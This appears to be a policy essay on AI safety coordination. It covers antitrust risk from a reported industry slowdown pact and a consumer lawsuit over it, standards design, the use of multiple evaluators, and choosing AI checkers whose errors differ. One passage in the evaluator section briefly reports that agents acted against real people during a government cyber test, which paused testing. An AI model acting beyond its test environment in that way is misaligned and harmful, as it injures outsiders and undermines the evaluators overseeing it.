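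Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. In business slang, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out. The article describes the exemption they wanted as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver. The scope matters because permission to discuss safety tests would raise much less concern than permission to delay products.

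On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in northern California. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide. They accuse OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

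According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite OpenAI's statement about its talks with Anthropic and Google as the confirmation. They also argue that by discussing a waiver, the companies showed they knew the legal risk.

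These allegations don't establish a violation. An agreement doesn't have to be secret or in writing, so the lack of internal documents doesn't defeat the claim. But executives can welcome an essay without promising to delay a product, and working on a common safety standard doesn't necessarily mean working on a slowdown. The plaintiffs will need facts that connect the public statements to a commitment, and evidence that customers received less than they otherwise would have.

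The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. If a court found that the companies had made an agreement and treated it as illegal per se, sincere concern would be no defence. However, the plaintiffs' argument about the waiver could discourage companies from asking whether cooperation is legal, because plaintiffs could use the question against them. This would affect cautious companies more than careless ones, because cautious companies are more likely to ask.

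Federal guidance might have reduced the uncertainty. In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but they withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, who was not yet FTC chairman, voted against the withdrawal. By June 2026, the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and several respondents asked them to protect joint work on AI safety. In November, antitrust experts were still calling for such guidance.

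### Exemption, guidance or regulation?

The case for an exemption is that companies may avoid even lawful cooperation if a mistake could lead to years of litigation. Felstead suggests amending the joint research law, which excludes agreements to restrict output, so that companies could pause in response to specific dangers. The process would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption for AI companies. The *Buist* lawsuit makes the fear of litigation more plausible, whether or not the plaintiffs win.

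The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption. One said that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards, and others doubted that Congress could write a good rule or keep it up to date. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel itself and didn't attach names to the quoted answers, so the survey is better evidence of the range of expert arguments than of how many lawyers hold each view.

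The most common answer was to reject an exemption but welcome guidance. The agencies could publish new guidelines, or the Justice Department could issue a business review letter, which tells a company how the department may respond to a particular plan. One expert preferred guidance because *Professional Engineers* might bar courts from balancing safety against competition, and because agencies can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

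The old guidelines wouldn't have helped the leading developers much. They described "safety zones" in which the agencies would presume cooperation lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could replace it. The leading AI companies together would probably fail both tests. The second test is still useful for AI, because independent research can also reveal mistakes that the joint project misses.

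A more basic weakness of guidance is that it doesn't stop private lawsuits. The *Buist* plaintiffs are consumers, who could have sued even if the FTC had approved everything the companies did. A statutory exemption would protect companies better, but for the same reason a badly written one would do more damage.

Some lawyers think existing law is enough. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. Hovenkamp's preference for a well-run standards organisation also fits within current law. This view is convincing for incident reports and safety tests, but it offers little to a developer who believes only a joint pause would prevent a disaster.

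Public regulation has the clearest legal advantage for a pause, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. Former FTC chair Lina Khan called on Congress in October to help regulate AI and dismissed the industry's attempts to police itself as "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

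Hovenkamp thinks too many interest groups influence legislation, and doubts that it can respond quickly enough to a changing technology. Regulation can also create the same barriers to entry as a private standard, since a start-up pays for a compulsory certificate whoever designed it. But under regulation, voters can hold a government responsible for the rule, and companies don't have to promise one another anything.

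### How to tell whether a standard has reduced competition

An effective safety standard will stop some products and delay others, so neither result proves that the standard has harmed competition. Investigators need to know what would have happened without it.

One way to estimate whether a safety standard has weakened competition is to compare the prices of models it covers with those of models it exempts. Suppose the prices of both had been falling by 30% a year. In the year after the standard takes effect, prices fall by only 15% for covered models and 25% for exempt ones. Something that affects all developers, such as more expensive chips, probably explains five points of the slowdown for covered models, and the standard might explain the other ten. This estimate could be too low, because the makers of exempt models may also keep their prices up if their competitors do. Investigators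 would also have to allow for changes in quality, since a safer or more capable model may be worth a higher price.

Records of applications would show whether the standard keeps out small companies. The standards body could publish how long each application took, what it cost and how many applicants gave up, with separate figures for large and small developers. A fall in the number of new companies would be weak evidence by itself, because most of them already can't afford to train a frontier model. If developers with enough money and a capable model left the market because of the certificate, that would be stronger evidence.

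Outside experts could detect an unfair exclusion by testing rejected and approved models without knowing which were which. If the rejected models were no more dangerous, the standard would have reduced choice without making anyone safer. For plastic conduit, similar evidence came later. Sales grew rapidly after the fire protection association reversed its decision, and builders still use plastic conduit widely. This suggests that the original vote had kept many customers from buying a product they wanted.

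Companies that have agreed to slow down might finish models that pass every safety test and then hold them back until their competitors are ready, or cut research budgets soon after a joint meeting. Internal documents could show whether a company was waiting for a safety fix or for a rival. Release dates alone can't show this, because several developers may independently discover the same danger and delay at the same time.

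## How can developers cooperate and keep their differences?

Developers can tell one another about failures without adopting one another's methods. If one company warns of a faulty software tool, its rivals can fix the tool and keep using their own methods to look for other faults. A practice is a good candidate for a common standard if people benefit greatly from everyone doing it the same way and a flaw in it would do little harm.

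| Practice | Common or varied? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and reporting channels | Common | Readers can combine reports from different companies |
| Names and units for test results | Common | Buyers and regulators can compare models |
| Basic precautions, such as checking a test environment's barriers | Common | Few people dispute their value |
| Test methods | Mostly varied | Different tests miss different faults |
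| Training approaches | Varied | Models may fail on different cases |
| Evaluators | Several | One evaluator's mistake or absence matters less |

Incident reports gain the most from a common format, because a failure that looks like bad luck at one company may be a pattern across the industry. Suppose five developers each see the same tool cause two accidents in a year. If they all describe the tool differently, nobody may notice that it caused ten accidents. Computer security has dealt with a similar problem since 1999 through Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list that gives each known software flaw its own number. Security companies use the same numbers but compete to find the flaws. A reporting form may lack a category for a new kind of accident, but a space for free text largely fixes that.

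OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for common measurements as well as common incident reports. Abbott (2026) argues in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* that antitrust agencies should also protect joint work on common testing methods. The case for common tests is weaker than the case for common incident reports, since a fault the tests miss can stay in every product. Developers could run a few common tests so that buyers can compare models, then put most of their effort into their own tests and share what they find.

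Varied training is harder to arrange, because no company will adopt a worse method just to be different. But when two methods work about equally well, an industry that uses both is less exposed to a flaw in either. Developers can also use the same type of document but write different contents. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) offers a taxonomy and writing advice for documents that describe how a model should behave. It also lists eight open problems, which are a good reason not to standardise the contents yet.

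### Rules that leave room for variety

A standard can require developers to show a result, such as that a model doesn't deceive its users, or it can prescribe a method, such as having reviewers read the model's written reasoning. Requiring only the result keeps a faulty method from becoming compulsory. But somebody then has to judge each developer's evidence, which takes more skill than checking that a developer followed instructions. A World Trade Organization agreement calls for governments to base product rules on performance rather than design where appropriate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes something similar for AI. Developers would write structured safety documents before continuing certain training runs. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation, but OpenAI describes that as an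 aspiration.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, California's frontier AI law (SB 53) requires major developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it too leaves the choice of standards and methods open. The reason, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report by Scott Singer and colleagues on how to implement the law, is that a government that acts before it has good evidence may entrench an ineffective policy, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. Under SB 53, companies therefore design their own practices and disclose their evidence, and public bodies check it.

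The Carnegie report treats the level of detail in these frameworks as an early choice with lasting effects. Nobody can verify a company's promise if it is only to run suitable tests, but a detailed state template may lead every company to run the same ones. Some pressure towards sameness already exists. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that the frameworks must show that they align with national and international standards. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that four duties, including a safety framework, recur in American and foreign legislation.

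A standard that prescribes a test method can let developers use another that works at least as well, so that a developer with a better test doesn't have to run both. The US Environmental Protection Agency approves alternative air pollution monitors after comparing their readings with those from its reference methods. With AI, this kind of comparison may make a better test look inaccurate, because its results will differ from the official test's when it finds faults the official test misses. It would be fairer to plant known faults in a model and count how many each test finds.

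Some state AI laws also accept equivalents, in the form of federal rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), developers in California, New York and Illinois may follow a federal rule instead of the state's if the state has approved it as substantially equivalent or stricter. California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for safety frameworks and audits. These provisions spare developers from following two sets of rules, but they don't help a developer that has invented a better test.

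An expiry date addresses a different problem, which is that a standard can survive because nobody gets around to changing it. With an expiry date, members must agree to keep a rule rather than agree to remove it. The American National Standards Institute, which approves standards written by other bodies, withdraws any that its sponsor has neither revised nor reaffirmed within ten years. Ten years is far too long for AI, but if the period were very short, companies would struggle to plan and a useful precaution could lapse during a dispute. SB 53 takes a milder approach, requiring large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and justify any material change within 30 days, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), but old frameworks don't expire.

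Standards bodies can also publish a method as guidance before they turn it into a rule. The Frontier Model Forum presents its *Frontier Capability Assessments* as a snapshot of current practices in a rapidly changing field. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards. Guidance lets developers try other methods, but careless developers can ignore it.

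A committee with open membership is less likely to overlook a fault that only outsiders have seen, or to write a rule that shuts outsiders out. Anyone can join the working groups of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Open groups can be slow, and a company can fill them with supporters, as the steel producers did in the plastic conduit case. The Task Force makes that tactic less effective by looking for rough consensus instead of counting votes. An AI body would have to keep some test material secret, because instructions for checking whether a model can help build a weapon could help someone build one. Abbott would deny legal protection to joint projects that exclude companies, unless there is a technical or investment-based reason for the exclusion. A body could still restrict dangerous material under that rule.

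When a committee publishes only its decision on a test, readers can't tell whether a quarter of its members thought the test was faulty. The International Accounting Standards Board publishes dissenting members' reasons alongside its standards. An AI standards body that did the same would show researchers where to look for a blind spot. Publishing dissents costs almost nothing, but a company might cite one as an excuse to ignore a standard, and members who fear being quoted in a lawsuit might keep quiet.

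### Several evaluators

Car safety shows how a second evaluator can find what the first one's tests miss. In the United States, both a government agency and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, crash-test new cars. In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which only a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Of the first 11 models tested, 3 earned one of the top two ratings. Manufacturers then improved their cars, but some fixed only the tested side. In 2016 the institute examined seven small SUVs with the top rating on the driver's side, and only one would have earned it on the passenger's side.

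Having several evaluators also keeps testing going when one has to stop. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents acted against real people during one of the British institute's cyber tests. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the end of September. If it had been the only evaluator, nobody outside the companies could have done this work in the meantime. Developers can also shut an evaluator out. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to obtain models and depends on the companies' goodwill.

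An international network of public evaluators already has ten members, including Britain, the United States, the European Union and Japan. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guide to best practice. Members can learn from one another through a shared guide, but if they all adopt the same tests, they will lose some of the benefit of having ten evaluators.

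Independent testing is expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which developers charge for text, in one inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and that OpenAI paid for them. Evaluators that all depend on the company they are examining may share a reluctance to offend it. A common fund that pays evaluators without letting a company choose them would reduce this problem.

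California is trying to create more auditors. In September 2026 its governor signed two laws, one setting criteria for independent verification organisations and the other creating a register of AI auditors by 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Neither law requires developers to be audited (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

### Choosing a checker by its errors

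A company that buys AI models can measure which of the available models make different mistakes, without waiting for developers to become more varied. Suppose the bank's main fraud detector, A, is wrong on 10% of payments and the bank wants a second model to check it. Checker B is wrong on 8% of payments, including 60% of those A gets wrong. Checker C is wrong on 12%, including only 20% of those A gets wrong. Whenever the two models disagree, an employee reviews the payment. The table shows what happens with 1,000 payments.

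| | Checker B | Checker C |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong, checker right (error caught) | 40 | 80 |
| Both wrong (error missed) | 60 | 20 |
| A right, checker wrong (false alarm) | 20 | 100 |
| Payments to review | 60 | 180 |

The joint failure rate is 6% with B and 2% with C, so C catches twice as many of A's errors, although it is less accurate than B. But C also produces five times as many false alarms. With C, the bank would review 120 more payments to catch 40 more errors, or three reviews for each extra error. C is therefore the better choice if a missed error costs more than three times as much as a review. The bank still needs the employee, because if it accepted C's answer whenever the models disagreed, it would be wrong on 12% of payments.

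*The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (2026) tested this idea on programs that label phrases in a text. Choosing a partner by how often it was right when the main program was wrong worked better than choosing by accuracy or by a symmetric measure of diversity, which treats both programs' errors alike. A symmetric measure can mislead. In the bank example, suppose a checker D misses 60 of A's errors and wrongly rejects 240 of A's correct answers. D would disagree with A more often than B or C does but catch no more errors than B.

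The same reasoning applies to larger panels. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proves that the most accurate models would form the best panel if their errors were independent. Because errors are correlated, its method repeatedly adds the model that provides the most new information about the right answer. In one example, a panel averaging 72% accuracy found the right answer and a panel averaging 81% did not, because nearly all the models in the second panel made the same mistake. The advantage of measured diversity is still uncertain, though. Chen estimated that mixed groups gain more when their models' errors are less correlated, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

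Knowing which company made a model is a poor substitute for measuring which errors it shares with other models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of quantities and found that errors were not noticeably more similar within a model family than across families. To choose well, however, the bank would need many checked payments. A is wrong on only one payment in ten, so the bank must check about 1,000 to find 100 of A's errors. Even then, its estimate of the share of those errors that C also misses would have a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 29%. The bank should repeat the measurement whenever a developer updates its model.

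### Training models to fail on different cases

Developers can also try to train models to make different errors. Boosting, an established method in machine learning, trains each new model with extra weight on the examples that earlier models got wrong. A company can easily do this with its own models, but it usually doesn't know which examples a rival's model gets wrong.

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, from November 2026, Lee Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Omer Reingold study several firms that must learn from the same dataset. They want the firms' programs to each be accurate but rarely all be wrong about the same person. If there is enough data to divide, each program can learn from its own part, and the programs' errors about a given person will be independent. If there isn't, each firm can train on the whole dataset with its own random seed. This helps when an error depends on the seed,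 but not when the data would cause it with any seed.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which separate seeds are enough. Suppose someone trains a program twice with the same seed, on two datasets drawn from the same population. The training method is pointwise replicable if, for any given person, the two programs agree with a probability of at least 1 − ρ. Let q be the probability that a single program is wrong about that person. If q is less than one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of datasets,

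P(all k programs are wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

The proof that consistency produces variety uses a table for one person, with a row for every seed and a column for every dataset. Each cell records whether the program is right about that person. Replicability makes most rows nearly uniform, so most seeds are either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. At most a share 2q of the seeds can be wrong more than half the time, since otherwise the overall error rate would exceed q. On a typical dataset, few seeds depart from their usual answer, so a new seed fails with probability at most 2q + √ρ, and k independent seeds all fail with probability at most (2q + √ρ)^k.

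If q is 10%, ρ is 0.01 and five firms use separate seeds, the bound is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, but it may not hold for up to one dataset in ten. A more general version of the theorem covers more datasets with a looser bound, and its best overall guarantee here is about 6%. Five separate datasets would reduce the risk to 0.001%.

The theorem applies to yes-or-no decisions with one fixed right answer. The paper contains no experiments, and it doesn't show that large language model training meets the replicability condition. Meeting that condition also requires a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues recommend dividing a larger dataset unless a firm needs replicability for some other reason.

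They also prove that in some cases only more data will help. One example is the rare group of qualified applicants, described earlier, who are missing from a shared dataset. If one person in 1,000 belongs to the group, a random dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of missing the group entirely. With 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%.

Sharing a base model adds another risk. Suppose half of all possible base models lead to a 1% error rate for a certain person and half lead to 19%, so the average is 10%. Three products built on separate base models would all fail that person at the same time in 0.1% of cases (0.1³). If they shared one, this would happen in 0.34% of cases, because a bad base model would affect all three.

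Two programs trained on separate halves of a fixed amount of data can have a better guarantee against both failing on the same case than one program trained on all of it has against failing. But each firm would give up some accuracy, and much of the benefit would go to applicants who get a second chance, so competing firms might not split data this way unless a regulator or a large customer asks them to.

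### Keeping a check that isn't AI

A check that doesn't rely on AI can catch an error that every model has learned. For example, the bank could hold any large first payment to a new account, whatever the models recommend. If this rule caught a third of the 60 errors that A and B both miss, it would stop 20. Such rules will also delay some honest customers.

The models tested in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* shared so many errors that the paper concluded improvement has to come from better models or from grounding (giving the model a reliable source, such as the text of the law). A lawyer can also look up the article of law that a model cites.

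Human checks work only if people remain able to do them. Regularly checking a sample of the payments the models agree on also gives employees practice in judging payments without help. They should decide before they see the models' answers, since they might otherwise accept those answers.

### What variety costs

Companies that are free to choose their own safety methods can choose weak ones. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify whether companies keep their commitments, and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Moses adds that no California law sets a substantive safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), by contrast, praises the law for leaving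 developers flexible in how they implement their safety measures.

A simple calculation supports the critics. Suppose five developers' models have the same faults, and each developer uses a different test that finds only 30% of them. If the tests miss faults independently and the developers share everything they find, together they find 83% of the faults (1 − 0.7⁵), barely more than one good test that finds 80%. If they don't share, each model keeps 70% of its faults. Using different tests is therefore most useful when each test meets a minimum standard. A regulator could require every test to find a certain share of planted faults and let developers decide how.

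Varied tests can also confuse buyers. If two models passed different safety tests, a hospital can't tell from the results which is safer, and may choose the one with the more impressive certificate. A common summary format would help if it listed what the evaluator tested, the model version, who paid for the test and what the test is known to miss. Buyers would still need the few common tests to compare models directly.

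Complying with several sets of rules can also be expensive for developers. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's audit laws because a separate state system could add to regulatory fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing. A small company may find it harder than a large one to prepare five different reports about the same model. Regulators could accept one report in a common format and still commission different tests, which would reduce paperwork without making the evaluators alike.
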